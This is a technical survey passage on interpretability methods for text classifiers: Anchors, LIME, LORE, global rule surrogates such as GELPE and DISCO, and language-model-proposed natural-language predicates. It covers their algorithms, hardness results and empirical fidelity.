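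| Rule | Rule precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 25% | 100% |
| "movie" | 25% | 50% |
| "not" | 50% | 50% |
| "bad" | 50% | 50% |
| "not" AND "bad" | 100% | 25% |
| "not" AND "bad" AND "movie" | 100% | 12.5% |
| All five words | 100% | 3.1% |

The search starts from the rule with no conditions and adds one word per round. After one round, "not" and "bad" are the best single-word rules, but both fall short of 95% precision. After two rounds, the rule that combines them meets the threshold. Adding "movie" would halve the coverage with no benefit, so Anchors returns "not" AND "bad".

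With a real classifier, all these precisions are estimates, and every sample requires a query. Anchors therefore uses an existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, to decide which candidate to sample next. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. It samples the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound until that bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a set tolerance, 0.1 in the paper. Anchors then keeps sampling the leader until its lower bound rises above 0.95 or its upper bound falls below 0.95. A short run of successes isn't enough, because a rule with a true precision of 90% would pass 20 tests out of 20 about 12% of the time. A rule with a true precision just below 95% would have to be tested 59 times before its chance of passing every test fell below 5%.

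Anchors keeps the ten best candidates in each round, because a search that kept only one could never undo a poor choice. Anchors always finds a qualifying rule, because a rule that contains every word of the text leaves no words to change and has a precision of 100%.

### Anchors on classifiers with a known answer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, tested Anchors on classifiers simple enough that the important words were already known. They noticed that the public software differs from the 2018 paper. By default, it gives each word outside the rule a one-half probability of being replaced by the placeholder "UNK" (for "unknown"), instead of looking for similar words.

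The software also looks for the shortest qualifying rule instead of the widest. Shorter rules usually cover more, and measuring coverage on real texts takes time and a collection of texts, which users often lack. Over the perturbations, the shortest rule is also the widest, because all n words of a rule survive their coin flips with probability (1/2)ⁿ, as in the table above. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already looked for the shortest rule in *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier version of the method. Over real texts, length is only a rough guide to coverage. "Sublime" is a shorter rule than "not" AND "bad", but it may apply to fewer reviews.

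The classifiers in the analysis represent a text by its TF-IDF weights. The weight of a word is the number of times it occurs in the text, multiplied by

v = log((N + 1) / (N_w + 1)) + 1

where N is the number of documents in a reference collection and N_w is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore get a larger v. Word order plays no role, and since "UNK" is not in the vocabulary, replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word.

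For their proofs, Lopardo and colleagues studied an exhaustive version of Anchors. It checks every candidate, keeps those with at least 95% precision, and picks the most precise of the shortest ones. This version never selects a word that the classifier ignores, but the public software, which uses samples and an approximate search, sometimes does.

Much of the analysis concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each word's TF-IDF weight by a learned coefficient λ and add the results. Using an approximation that improves with the number of distinct words, Lopardo and colleagues proved that Anchors selects only words that count towards the label. It adds words from the highest λ × v to the lowest, where v is the word's inverse document frequency, until the rule is precise enough. If two words have the same coefficient, the rarer one comes first.

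The team then ran the public software on logistic regression classifiers for three sets of reviews. They compared the words in each rule with the same number of top words by λ × v, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. The average was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for the film site IMDB. When the classifier was less than 75% confident, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When a classifier is very confident, many short rules pass the threshold and the software picks more or less at random among them, so the rules are least useful for identifying which words matter most.

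Lopardo and colleagues found a similar pattern for neural networks with 3 to 20 layers, replacing λ with the rate at which the network's score changes with the word's weight. The similarity was 0.45 to 0.76 overall and 0.68 to 0.83 for predictions made with less than 75% confidence. These networks also used TF-IDF weights, so the results may not hold for language models, which take word order into account.

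Anchors can omit a word that the classifier requires if the word is repeated often enough. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors returns both words, but if "very" occurs five times, it returns only "good". With only "good" fixed, the label stays positive as long as at least one "very" remains. Four occurrences all disappear with probability 1/16, so the rule "good" has a precision of 93.75%, just under the threshold. Five all disappear with probability 1/32, which raises the precision to 96.9%, above the threshold. The public software mostly behaved as predicted, with some variation between runs.

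### Where Anchors and LIME disagree

LIME, an earlier method by the same three researchers, also perturbs the text but returns a score for every word instead of a rule. It deletes random words from about 1,000 copies of the text, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts these outputs from the words that remain. Each word's weight in that model is its estimated influence.

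Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, ran LIME and Anchors on simple classifiers. One labelled a review positive if it contained "not" and "bad", or if it contained "good". For a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the highest weight and gave "not" and "bad" smaller, equal weights. Anchors returned only "good", because that word is sufficient by itself and makes a shorter rule than "not" and "bad" together. It returned the same rule for a classifier that looked only for "good". The rule is true of both classifiers, so a reader cannot tell from it which one made the prediction.

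LIME also shows evidence against a label. For a logistic regression classifier with coefficients of +5 for "good" and −1 for "love", LIME gave both words a weight, while Anchors again returned only "good". Repeated words don't affect LIME the way they affect Anchors, because LIME deletes all occurrences of a word at once.

On the three review collections, Lopardo and Garreau found that LIME was better than Anchors at identifying the most important words of a logistic regression classifier. LIME was also faster on long texts, averaging 0.7 seconds per IMDB review against 34 seconds for Anchors. The accuracy comparison favours LIME because Anchors looks for a set of words sufficient for the prediction and does not rank them.

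Anchors has the advantage when people want to apply an explanation to new inputs. In "This movie is not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader might wrongly expect "not" to help in "This movie is not good" as well. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated such readers on three tabular data sets. Anchors gave the right prediction in 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases where its rules applied, while LIME's explanations, applied to every case, were right in 65.7% to 81.0%. A reader who used LIME only when its linear model was confident enough could match the precision of Anchors, and neither method then had consistently better coverage. But the researchers set that confidence level using the test data, which a real reader could not do. In a small user study, people also predicted a model's behaviour more precisely with anchors.

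### LORE: a rule from a local decision tree

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) takes the rule from a local surrogate tree instead of building it condition by condition. Its method, LORE, generates neighbours with a genetic algorithm rather than purely at random. The algorithm starts with copies of the input, repeatedly mixes and mutates them, and keeps the most suitable ones. All the neighbours should be similar to the input, with half sharing its label and half having a different one. The rule is the path that the input follows through the tree.

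The tree's other paths provide counterfactual rules, which describe small changes that would reverse the label. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 applies for a loan, and the rule is "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny". The nearest paths to approval require an income above 900 or a different kind of job. These changes reverse the tree's label but may not reverse the black box's. In tests with several classifiers and data sets, the black box gave the tree's label to only 59% of the inputs that LORE had altered in this way.

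Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times each on the same input and found that LORE was more stable. Its rules also covered more cases with similar precision. However, all the tests used tabular data. They left text for future work and suggested first turning each text into a table of concepts.

### The cost of the search and ways to reduce it

Anchors may need thousands of queries for one explanation, which is slow when the classifier is a large language model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation when the 2024 model Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, classified the sentiment of short film reviews.

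Their method saves time by reusing unfinished rules. When it explains a text from scratch, it stores an early, general version of the rule with a precision of about 80%. For a new text, it looks for a similar text in memory and replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new text. A rule about "best" from one review could become a rule about "nice" in another. The normal search then adds words until the rule reaches 95% precision.

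This reduced the average time to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. The average rule length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 words, and the rules' coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For a random forest, which takes much less computation to query, the method was only 1.69 times as fast as Anchors. A text's explanation can now depend on which texts the system explained before it.

The confidence setting matters too. Yu and colleagues ran both methods with δ = 0.6. By the formula above, this guarantees the precision threshold with a probability of only 40%, compared with 95% in the 2018 paper.

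### What is provably hard

Better engineering can only partly reduce the computation needed to find local rules. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) collects the known results on how hard the problem is. When all inputs are equally likely, deciding whether some rule with at most k conditions reaches a given precision is NP-hard even for decision trees. This means that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is harder still for neural networks, because checking a single rule involves counting over a vast number of inputs.

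Finding a rule close to the shortest is also hard. For an input with d features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a rule within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α above 0. With 100 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 63, hardly better than the factor of at most 100 that comes from using every feature as a condition. These are worst-case results, and Anchors often finds short rules in practice, but it does not guarantee that they are the shortest.

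Koriche and Bounia show that a related global problem is easier. They look for a small set K of features that largely determines the classifier's label across all inputs. To score a set, one draws a random input x and a second random input z that has the same values as x on K:

relevance(K) = P(f(x) = f(z))

Relevance is the local precision averaged over all inputs. Adding a condition to a local explanation can lower its precision. For example, if a positive review contains the word "slow", a rule that keeps "slow" makes a positive label less likely. But fixing one more feature never lowers the average over all inputs.

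Their algorithm breaks the classifier's behaviour into contributions from small groups of features and estimates the large contributions through queries. It then discards features with little influence and tries every set of k remaining features. With high probability, the relevance of the set it selects is within a chosen error ε of the best possible. If each feature has at most c values, the running time is polynomial in the total number of features and in (ck/ε)ᵏ, so it grows steeply only with k, the size of the explanation.

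On nine tabular tasks with 8 to 20 features, the algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs. A greedy method that adds one feature at a time found it in 211, and its error was never more than 0.018 above the best possible. The greedy method took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features on the data sets reported in detail. At around 60 features, the new algorithm needs several hours and its guarantee is no longer useful. It also assumes that features are independent, which is false of words because a text with "Los" is much more likely to contain "Angeles". Its output is a list of features rather than a rule, since it does not state which values lead to which label.

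### Exceptions to the rule

Even a rule with 95% precision may fail on ordinary texts, because precision is measured only on perturbed versions of the original text. "The acting was bad and the plot did not help" contains both "not" and "bad", but a sensible classifier would label it negative. Neither way of perturbing "This movie is not bad" could have produced this sentence, since both leave the kept words in place and never insert extra words.

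Many perturbations are texts that nobody would write, such as "UNK movie UNK not bad" under the default settings. Substituting similar words only partly solves this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that answers questions about pictures and found that, for one picture, the word "What" was enough to produce the answer "dog". This is a useful discovery about the system, but one of the questions behind it was the nonsensical "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

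Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked anchors without relying on samples. They translated classifiers made of many small decision trees into logical formulas and used a solver to search for any input that satisfied a rule but received a different label. All five data sets were tables, on subjects such as income and credit. The solver found at least one counterexample for 3.0% of the rules on the loan data set, but for 80.5% to 99.7% on the other four.

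In a smaller example from the paper, Anchors produced the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins" to explain why a classifier labelled a pit viper a reptile. A toad satisfies all four conditions, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. The toad was in the original data, so this counterexample isn't an artificial combination of features.

Defenders of Anchors can reply that its guarantee was always statistical. A threshold of 95% allows exceptions, while the solver rejects a rule if it finds even one exception among all possible inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues call their own result unsurprising for local methods. Rules without exceptions are also much longer. On the German credit data, the shortest ones averaged 6.3 conditions, compared with 2.2 for Anchors. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) objects that the 2018 paper describes anchors as sufficient, so that changes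 to other features "do not matter", and that a sufficient rule ought to pass a formal check. The reply is sound for the formula, but the 2018 paper's description implies a stronger guarantee than the formula gives.

A fairer test would measure how often a rule fails, not whether it ever does. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, by Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, did this by counting inputs. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) also measured precision directly. It found that Anchors, at its default threshold of 0.95, did not produce rules that were both precise and short, even when it sampled uniformly to make the comparison fair. Its rules also often included features that the tree had not used in its decision. The statistical reply does not answer this finding, although the finding also comes from tabular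 data rather than text.

Rules for different texts can also conflict. One review might yield "if 'delicious', then positive" and another "if 'rude', then negative", and both apply to "Delicious food, rude waiter". Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because each rule is precise, but each rule's precision is measured on perturbations of a different text. Two reviews with opposite labels could even receive the same rule. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) therefore distinguishes precision from consistency, which measures how uniformly the classifier labels the inputs that receive the same rule and can be low even when precision is high.

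Other rules are so specific that they apply to almost no other inputs. In one example from the 2018 paper, a classifier gave a man only a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his data would have reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and country. Even typical rules can be narrow. For a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, the average anchor covered 1.1% of the test cases. Understanding more of a classifier's behaviour therefore takes many rules, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest choosing a set that covers as many inputs as possible.

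## Rule sets fitted to a classifier's outputs

Collecting rules one text at a time is slow, and rules from different texts can conflict. An analyst can instead fit a single rule set, called a global surrogate, to the labels the classifier gives a whole collection of texts. The analyst records the classifier's labels for thousands of texts, and software turns each text into a row of predicates, such as "contains 'refund'" or "contains an adjective whose subject is a proper noun". A learning algorithm then searches for a small set of rules that reproduces the labels, and the analyst measures fidelity on texts the algorithm has not seen.

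The texts are real, so the rules don't depend on how the classifier reacts to gibberish. The difficulty is the number of possible predicates. One of the collections below has 41,356 different words, but a readable rule set can include perhaps a few dozen. The methods differ mainly in how they reduce this number. Some use grammar or groups of related words instead of individual words, and others keep only the words or phrases that seem to affect the classifier.

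### Replacing words with grammar

Binder and colleagues studied two tasks in which BERT labels single words instead of whole texts. In one, it marks aspect terms, which name what a reviewer has an opinion about, such as "fish" in "The fish was good!". In the other, it marks sentiment terms, such as "good". The data were 150,000 sentences from restaurant reviews and 150,000 from laptop reviews. The predicates covered part-of-speech tags, WordNet senses, dependency relations, semantic roles, the distance between two words, and whether two words refer to the same thing.

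One of the resulting rules marks an adjective as a sentiment term if its subject is a proper noun. It finds "huge" in "The Homeburger was huge" and "amazing" in "the BurgerBarn is amazing". In the restaurant reviews, it reproduces about 350 of BERT's sentiment terms with 89% precision. A rule for words that mean "good" and modify a noun reproduces over 1,000 with 99% precision. BERT marked 186,204 sentiment terms in these reviews, so the team needed many such rules.

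The team used 65% of the sentences for training, 15% for validation and 20% for the final test. A candidate rule had to occur at least ten times in the training sentences. The algorithm started with an empty set and added a rule whenever doing so raised the F1 score on the validation sentences. If two rules gave the same word different labels, the word took the label from the more precise rule.

This criterion lets in looser rules than one might expect. F1 can be written as

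F1 = 2M / (A + P)

where A is the number of words that the rules mark, P is the number that BERT marks, and M is the number that both mark. Suppose a new rule marks a further a words, and BERT also marks m of them. F1 then rises whenever m/a is greater than half the current F1. If the current F1 is 0.58, a rule that is wrong about 70% of its new words still improves the score.

In restaurant reviews, for example, BERT marked 9.9% of the words as aspect terms, so marking every word would give an F1 of about 18%.

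| Conditions in each rule | Number of rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tag or word sense | 27 | 44.1% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| One specific word | 1,169 | 75.5% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Up to two tags or senses and a relation | 2,791 | 56.9% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| Up to two specific words and a relation | 9,770 | 75.6% | 81.1% | 78.2% |

The 27 short grammatical rules catch most of BERT's aspect terms, but more than half of the words they mark are not among them, because a condition such as "is a noun" also matches "friend" in "I went with a friend". A rule about a specific word, such as "'flavorful' is a sentiment term", is likely to be right when it applies, but it does not cover "tasty", so high recall takes hundreds of these rules. The other three combinations of task and data set followed the same pattern. F1 was 53% to 66% for 15 to 35 short grammatical rules and 78%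 to 82% for 5,491 to 9,770 longer word rules.

Binder and colleagues suggest the longer grammatical rules as a compromise. By their count, a reader has to know 237 different words, tags and relations for these rules and 1,169 for the single-word rules. But the compromise looks poor by the number of rules, because a reader would have to go through 2,791 instead of 1,169. The F1 would also be nine points lower. The study measured comprehensibility only through such counts, so it doesn't show which set people would find easier.

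The team also checked the rules for signs of discrimination, and none referred to gender or origin. This is weak evidence that BERT has no such bias. A bias that affects only a few sentences may not produce a rule that occurs ten times and raises F1, and even the best rule sets miss about a fifth of BERT's labels.

### Grouping rare words

A rule about a group of related words can cover many more texts than a rule about one word. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) call such groups metafeatures in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*. Their classifiers were logistic regression models, which they treated as black boxes because a person can read each word weight but can't take in thousands of them.

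The groups come from non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts with a table X that has one row for each text and one column for each word, and approximates it as

X ≈ LR

L has one column for each of k groups, and R gives the weight of every word in every group. Neither contains negative numbers. Ramon and colleagues assigned each word only to the group where its weight was highest. A text's score for a group is the share of the text's words that belong to that group. They fitted a decision tree to predict the classifier's labels from these scores, so a rule might read "if more than 5% of the words belong to the delay group, then not positive". The tree had at most five levels, which limits it to 32 rules with up to five conditions each. They tried values of k between 10 and 1,000 and chose the one with the highest fidelity on separate validation data.

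Across nine data sets, grouping raised fidelity by an average of 6.05 percentage points. Seven of the sets record behaviour, such as which films people watched, and two of those seven account for most of the gain. Without those two, the average gain is 2.4 points. Fidelity barely changed on the two text sets. In one, the classifier labels tweets about airlines as positive or not, and in the other, it labels newsgroup posts as about atheism or not.

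| Text collection | Measure | Always "no" | Single words | Word groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tweets | Fidelity | about 84% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Airline tweets | F1 | 0% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | Fidelity | about 96% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| Newsgroup posts | F1 | 0% | 32.7% | 27.7% |

The "always no" column reflects how the team set up the classifiers, which give a positive label about as often as it occurs in the training data. For the newsgroup posts, that is only 4.2% of the time, so always answering "no" would match the classifier on about 96% of posts. A fidelity of 96% therefore means almost nothing here, and the low F1 shows that the rules miss most of the posts that the classifier labels as about atheism.

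Ramon and colleagues found that grouping features helped most when the best group carried much more information about the labels than the best single feature. Grouping helps less when a few words already separate the labels well.

Grouping also made the text explanations less stable. Ramon and colleagues refitted the rules to ten random resamples of the training texts and compared which predicates the rules used. The average overlap for single words was 33% on the tweets and 26% on the posts. For groups, it was 18% and 16%, partly because the method recomputes the groups for each resample. Someone who repeats the analysis on slightly different data may therefore get rules about different groups. The meaning of a group is also uncertain, because an analyst has to infer it from the words with the highest weights. Ramon and colleagues assume that these words make sense together but did not test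 this on readers.

An existing vocabulary of concepts avoids this guesswork. In *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction*, Moradi and Samwald (2020) used software to map passages to entries in a standard medical vocabulary. They looked for sets of concepts that strongly predict one of the classifier's labels, even if the sets are rare. A concept that occurs in many passages may be little help in predicting a passage's label, although most pattern searches start from frequent combinations.

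The method keeps sets with a confidence of at least 0.7. The paper's formula for confidence is P(set | label) / P(set), which can exceed 1, but its examples run from 0.72 to 1.0 and look more like P(label | set), the usual definition. To label a new passage, the method adds up the confidence values of all matching sets for each label and picks the label with the highest total. For a sentence about aspirin after heart attacks, the matching sets were "aspirin therapy" (1.0) and "cardiovascular morbidity" (0.79), and the label was "treatment for disease". Every part of a set must also pass the threshold alone, so the method can't find two concepts that are informative only in combination.

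Moradi and Samwald tested this on 731 medical passages, each given one of eight labels by BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text. Fidelity was 91.7%, compared with 84.9% for LIME and 77.5% for MUSE, a method that builds if-then rules from frequent combinations. They do not report how often always predicting the most common label would have agreed with BioBERT.

### Keeping the words that affect the classifier

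If two words nearly always occur together, labels alone often can't show which one a classifier uses. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) therefore first calculated how important each word was to the trained network. They multiplied the inputs by these scores, simplified the result, and then fitted if-then-else rules to the network's predictions.

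Their network sorted newsgroup posts into four topics. The rules reached a macro-averaged F1 (the mean of the four topics' F1 scores) of 0.80 against the network's predictions. Always naming the same topic would score 0.10 if the four were equally common. In a follow-up, *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) used skipgrams, which are word sequences that may have gaps. They applied the method to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and tested it on clinical texts and reviews. They criticise other rule methods for producing explanations that often hardly depend on the model's parameters.

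GELPE also selects words by importance, but takes the scores from an existing local explainer such as LIME. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues first compared seven local explainers on BERT classifiers in *From large language models to small logic programs* (2024). They averaged each word's scores over many texts and checked whether the explainers ranked the same words highly. Most pairs of explainers hardly correlated. LIME and SHAP, which both score words by altering the input, showed no correlation even on simple text-message spam detection.

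GELPE builds a separate rule set from each explainer instead of merging these conflicting explanations. It keeps the K words with the highest average scores for each label, adds pairs of these words that occur within five words of each other, and records which words and pairs each text contains. It then trains a decision tree to predict BERT's labels from these records. Finally, it turns each path through the tree into a rule and orders the rules so that each applies only if no earlier rule matches.

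Results differed greatly between explainers. The table shows results for spam in YouTube comments and for tweets about the 2016 US election, which BERT labelled by the moral values they expressed, such as fairness or harm.

| Texts | Explainer | K | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | SHAP | 50 | 14 | 5.2 | 43.2% |
| YouTube comments | LIME | 50 | 32 | 6.7 | 88.0% |
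| YouTube comments | LIME | 150 | 57 | 9.4 | 94.0% |
| Election tweets | SHAP | 250 | 16 | 4.1 | 70.5% |
| Election tweets | LIME | 200 | 130 | 10.7 | 76.6% |
| Election tweets | Gradient | 250 | 369 | 17.9 | 76.8% |

The gradient explainer scores a word by how quickly the output changes with it. With SHAP and 50 words per label, the rules for YouTube comments agreed with BERT less than half the time. With LIME, 32 rules agreed with BERT 88% of the time. Some of these rules concern words like "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe", and the last labels all remaining comments as spam.

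Agiollo and colleagues propose using fidelity to identify the more reliable explainers, which would favour LIME in most of their tests. This supports LIME less than it seems to, because the tree needs words that predict BERT's labels, and a word can do this without influencing BERT. They also don't report the fidelity of always choosing the most common label. On text-message spam, the LIME rules scored between 86.2% and 86.8% at every setting, possibly because they labelled nearly every message "not spam". *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) used GELPE as a baseline on systems that detect harmful content, and GELPE's fidelity was mostly lower than that of the newer method.

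### Testing whether a phrase causes the label

Putting a phrase into other texts is a direct way to find out whether it affects the classifier. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) uses this test to search for shortcuts. It returns rules about phrases that push the classifier towards a label, such as "if the text contains 'because he's', then negative", and doesn't try to reproduce all the classifier's labels.

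DISCO begins with word sequences that occur often in the training data. For each sequence s and each label y from the classifier, it calculates the normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(s; y) = log(P(y | s) / P(y)) / (−log P(s, y))

The value is 1 if the sequence and the label always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose the classifier labels half of all reviews negative, 10% of reviews contain "because he's", and the classifier labels 90% of those negative. The value is then log(0.9 / 0.5) / (−log 0.09), or about 0.24.

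A high value shows only that the two occur together. Reviewers might write "because he's" mainly when they complain about an actor, and the complaint, rather than the phrase, might cause the prediction. DISCO therefore inserts the phrase into texts to which the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities for both labels. It keeps the rule if the average probability for the rule's label then exceeds 0.7. "Because he's" passed this test on a BERT model, although the phrase expresses no opinion.

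The share of candidate phrases that passed the test varied widely. In SST-2, a collection of short texts from film reviews, 17 of 67 passed. In a collection of full-length film reviews, 154 of 228 did. In MultiRC, where the classifier judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is true, 127 of 130 did. Nearly all the MultiRC phrases may really influence the classifier, but some may have passed because the altered texts are often garbled, as in "generic slasher-movie nonsense, this film s not without style". If garbled text pushes a classifier towards "false", any phrase linked to that label could pass. Inserting random phrases of the same length would show how often this happens.

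Zhang and colleagues also tested whether DISCO could find known shortcuts. They added meaningless phrases, such as "acceptable retrieval conditional", to the training texts of four data sets. In the easiest setting, 80% of the texts contained an added phrase, and each phrase appeared with the same label 90% of the time. DISCO found all the phrases in three data sets and 62% of them in SST-2.

When only 20% of the texts contained a planted phrase and the phrase matched its label 60% of the time, DISCO found none of the planted phrases in either set of film reviews. It found 12% of them in MultiRC and 38% in a set of climate claims. Some of these misses may be correct, because a classifier may not learn such a weak cue. The study compared versions of DISCO only with one another, so it doesn't show whether a simpler search would have found as many.

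A phrase can pass the test without being a shortcut in this report's sense. "The best movie", for example, should make a film review look positive. DISCO leaves people to judge which phrases are shortcuts, and Zhang and colleagues asked four machine learning developers which rules gave a wrong reason for the label. The developers agreed completely on the MultiRC rules, some of which consisted only of punctuation. For one model on SST-2, they agreed no more often than chance. Many of that model's rules were very short, such as "'n't' means negative", which is reasonable evidence in some sentences but misleading in "you won't regret it".

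### How long the rule set has to be

Larger rule sets usually match the classifier better. In the medical study, Moradi and Samwald limited the number of concept sets for each label. Fidelity was 69.8% with a limit of 10 per label and 89.0% with a limit of 50. With eight labels, the larger limit allows up to 400 sets. On the election tweets, going from 16 rules to 369 added only about six points.

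Whether more rules would help depends on why the existing ones fall short. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which explains classifiers of points in a network, distinguishes two causes: the predicates may leave out information that the classifier uses, or the rule set may be too small to use the information they contain. In the restaurant reviews, expanding the grammatical rules from 27 to 2,791 raised F1 by 7.6 points, while 1,169 single-word rules scored 16.6 points higher than the original 27. This suggests that the predicates were the main problem. A tag such as "noun" does not distinguish "fish" from "friend", and extra rules can only partly make up for that.

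Better predicates can therefore make a rule set more faithful without making it longer. Ramon and colleagues showed this on behavioural data rather than text. In one data set, they explained a classifier that predicted the gender of people on a Czech social network from their ratings of other profiles. With trees limited to five levels in both cases, rules about single features matched the classifier on 77.2% of people, and rules about groups of features matched it on 94.5%.

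A rule set can also be harder to read than its number of rules suggests. GELPE's final rule for YouTube comments is just "spam", but it applies only when none of the previous 31 rules match, so a reader has to know all of them to understand it. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) favors rules that state all their conditions, because people can then check or edit one rule without reviewing the rest. Long ordered sets can even run more slowly than a neural classifier. On tweets about Black Lives Matter, GELPE's largest LIME rule set took 0.235 seconds per tweet, while BERT took 0.028 seconds on an ordinary processor.

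Recent work pays more attention to how to combine rules after finding them. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate step. It runs a local explainer on many inputs and looks for sets of features that the explainer often marks as important together. For each set, it finds ranges of values that contain inputs with only one label, then selects a small number of these ranges that together cover the inputs. Müller and colleagues found that the selection procedure in Anchors could leave a label without any rule if the user asked for too few rules.

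CFIRE can also try several local explainers and keep the one that gives the best rules, which is a practical way to handle the disagreement that Agiollo and colleagues found. Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 models, 50 for each of 14 tasks, because equally accurate models can reach the same label for different reasons. The GELPE experiments used only one trained BERT model per data set, so their results might change with another training run. However, all 14 CFIRE tasks used tabular data, and someone would still need to choose the predicates for text.

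*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) tests rule extraction on language models with planted behaviours. One instruction makes the model write several paragraphs whenever a topic scores at most 2 out of 5 for how common it is and at least 3 for how positive it is. Because the correct rule is known, the study can check whether a method recovers it. It considers the size of a rule set only together with its fidelity, since a short set is useless if it misses the behaviour. The predicates here use scores for qualities of a topic, which neither a word list nor a parser provides.

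## Conditions written in plain language by a language model

A language model can write conditions in plain language, such as "asks how to make a weapon" or "sounds disappointed", and decide whether a text meets them. In the methods below, one model looks at examples and proposes such conditions, called natural-language predicates, and a second model, the checking model, decides which texts each predicate is true of. Both are usually separate from the classifier being explained.

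### Proposing predicates and checking them

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, look for a phrase that is true of one group of texts more often than of another. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, proposes the phrases. It is given five texts from each group and completes the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1 …", for example with "is military-related". Because five texts are a small sample, the procedure is repeated with different texts until there are 60 candidates. Some samples contain only texts that a separately trained classifier can easily assign to one group, because these show the difference most clearly.

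The checking model then compares one text from each group. V(s, x₁, x₀) is 1 if it judges that predicate s fits x₁ better than x₀, and 0 otherwise. It answers again with the texts swapped, and the pair gets the score

½ (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

A predicate scores 1 on a pair of texts if it points to the text from group 1, 0 if it points to the text from group 0, and ½ if it doesn't separate them. The system ranks the candidates by their average score over 400 random pairs and returns the best five.

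For yes-or-no predicates, this gives the same ranking as the difference in frequency between the two groups. Suppose "is military-related" is true of 70% of texts in group 1 and 20% in group 0. In a random pair, the chance that only the text from group 1 is military-related is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the chance that only the text from group 0 is military-related is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The average score is ½ (0.56 − 0.06 + 1) = 0.75, which equals ½ (0.7 − 0.2 + 1).

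How the analyst forms the groups determines what the phrase explains. If group 1 contains the messages that a spam filter labels spam, "mentions a prize" is a one-predicate rule about the filter. If it contains the texts that strongly activate one neuron (a unit of a neural network), the phrase describes that neuron. If the groups come from labels that people assigned, the phrase describes the data rather than a classifier, as with GrASP's patterns for SNLI.

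Zhong and colleagues worked through such a case with a collection of text messages that people had labelled as spam or not spam. The system produced the description "has a higher number of hyperlinks" for the spam. The team then tested a language model trained on the collection on ten of their own work messages that contained links. The model labelled all ten as spam, then labelled all ten as not spam after the team removed the links. Ten messages is a small sample, but removing the links tests their effect directly. Grouping the messages by the model's own labels could not have replaced this test, because the model was 99% accurate on ordinary messages from the collection and its labels would have produced almost the same two groups as the human ones.

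The main evaluation used 54 two-label tasks for which people had already described the positive class. The team counted a task as a success if at least one of the five returned phrases meant the same, or nearly the same, as a human description.

| Proposer | Extra training | Checking model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | no | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | yes | 17 of 54 (31%) |
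| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | yes | yes | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | yes | yes | 41 of 54 (76%) |

The extra training used 302 example predicates with texts that did or did not fit them. In one case, the system's description was better than the human one. Researchers had used a well-known data set to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, which matches how the data set's makers had collected the sentences.

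The checking model was the weaker part. Even with the correct human description, it was far from separating the two classes perfectly, and it detected hyperlinks less reliably than a simple program would. The method also produces only a single phrase, while a classifier may respond to several unrelated things.

### Testing a description on newly written texts

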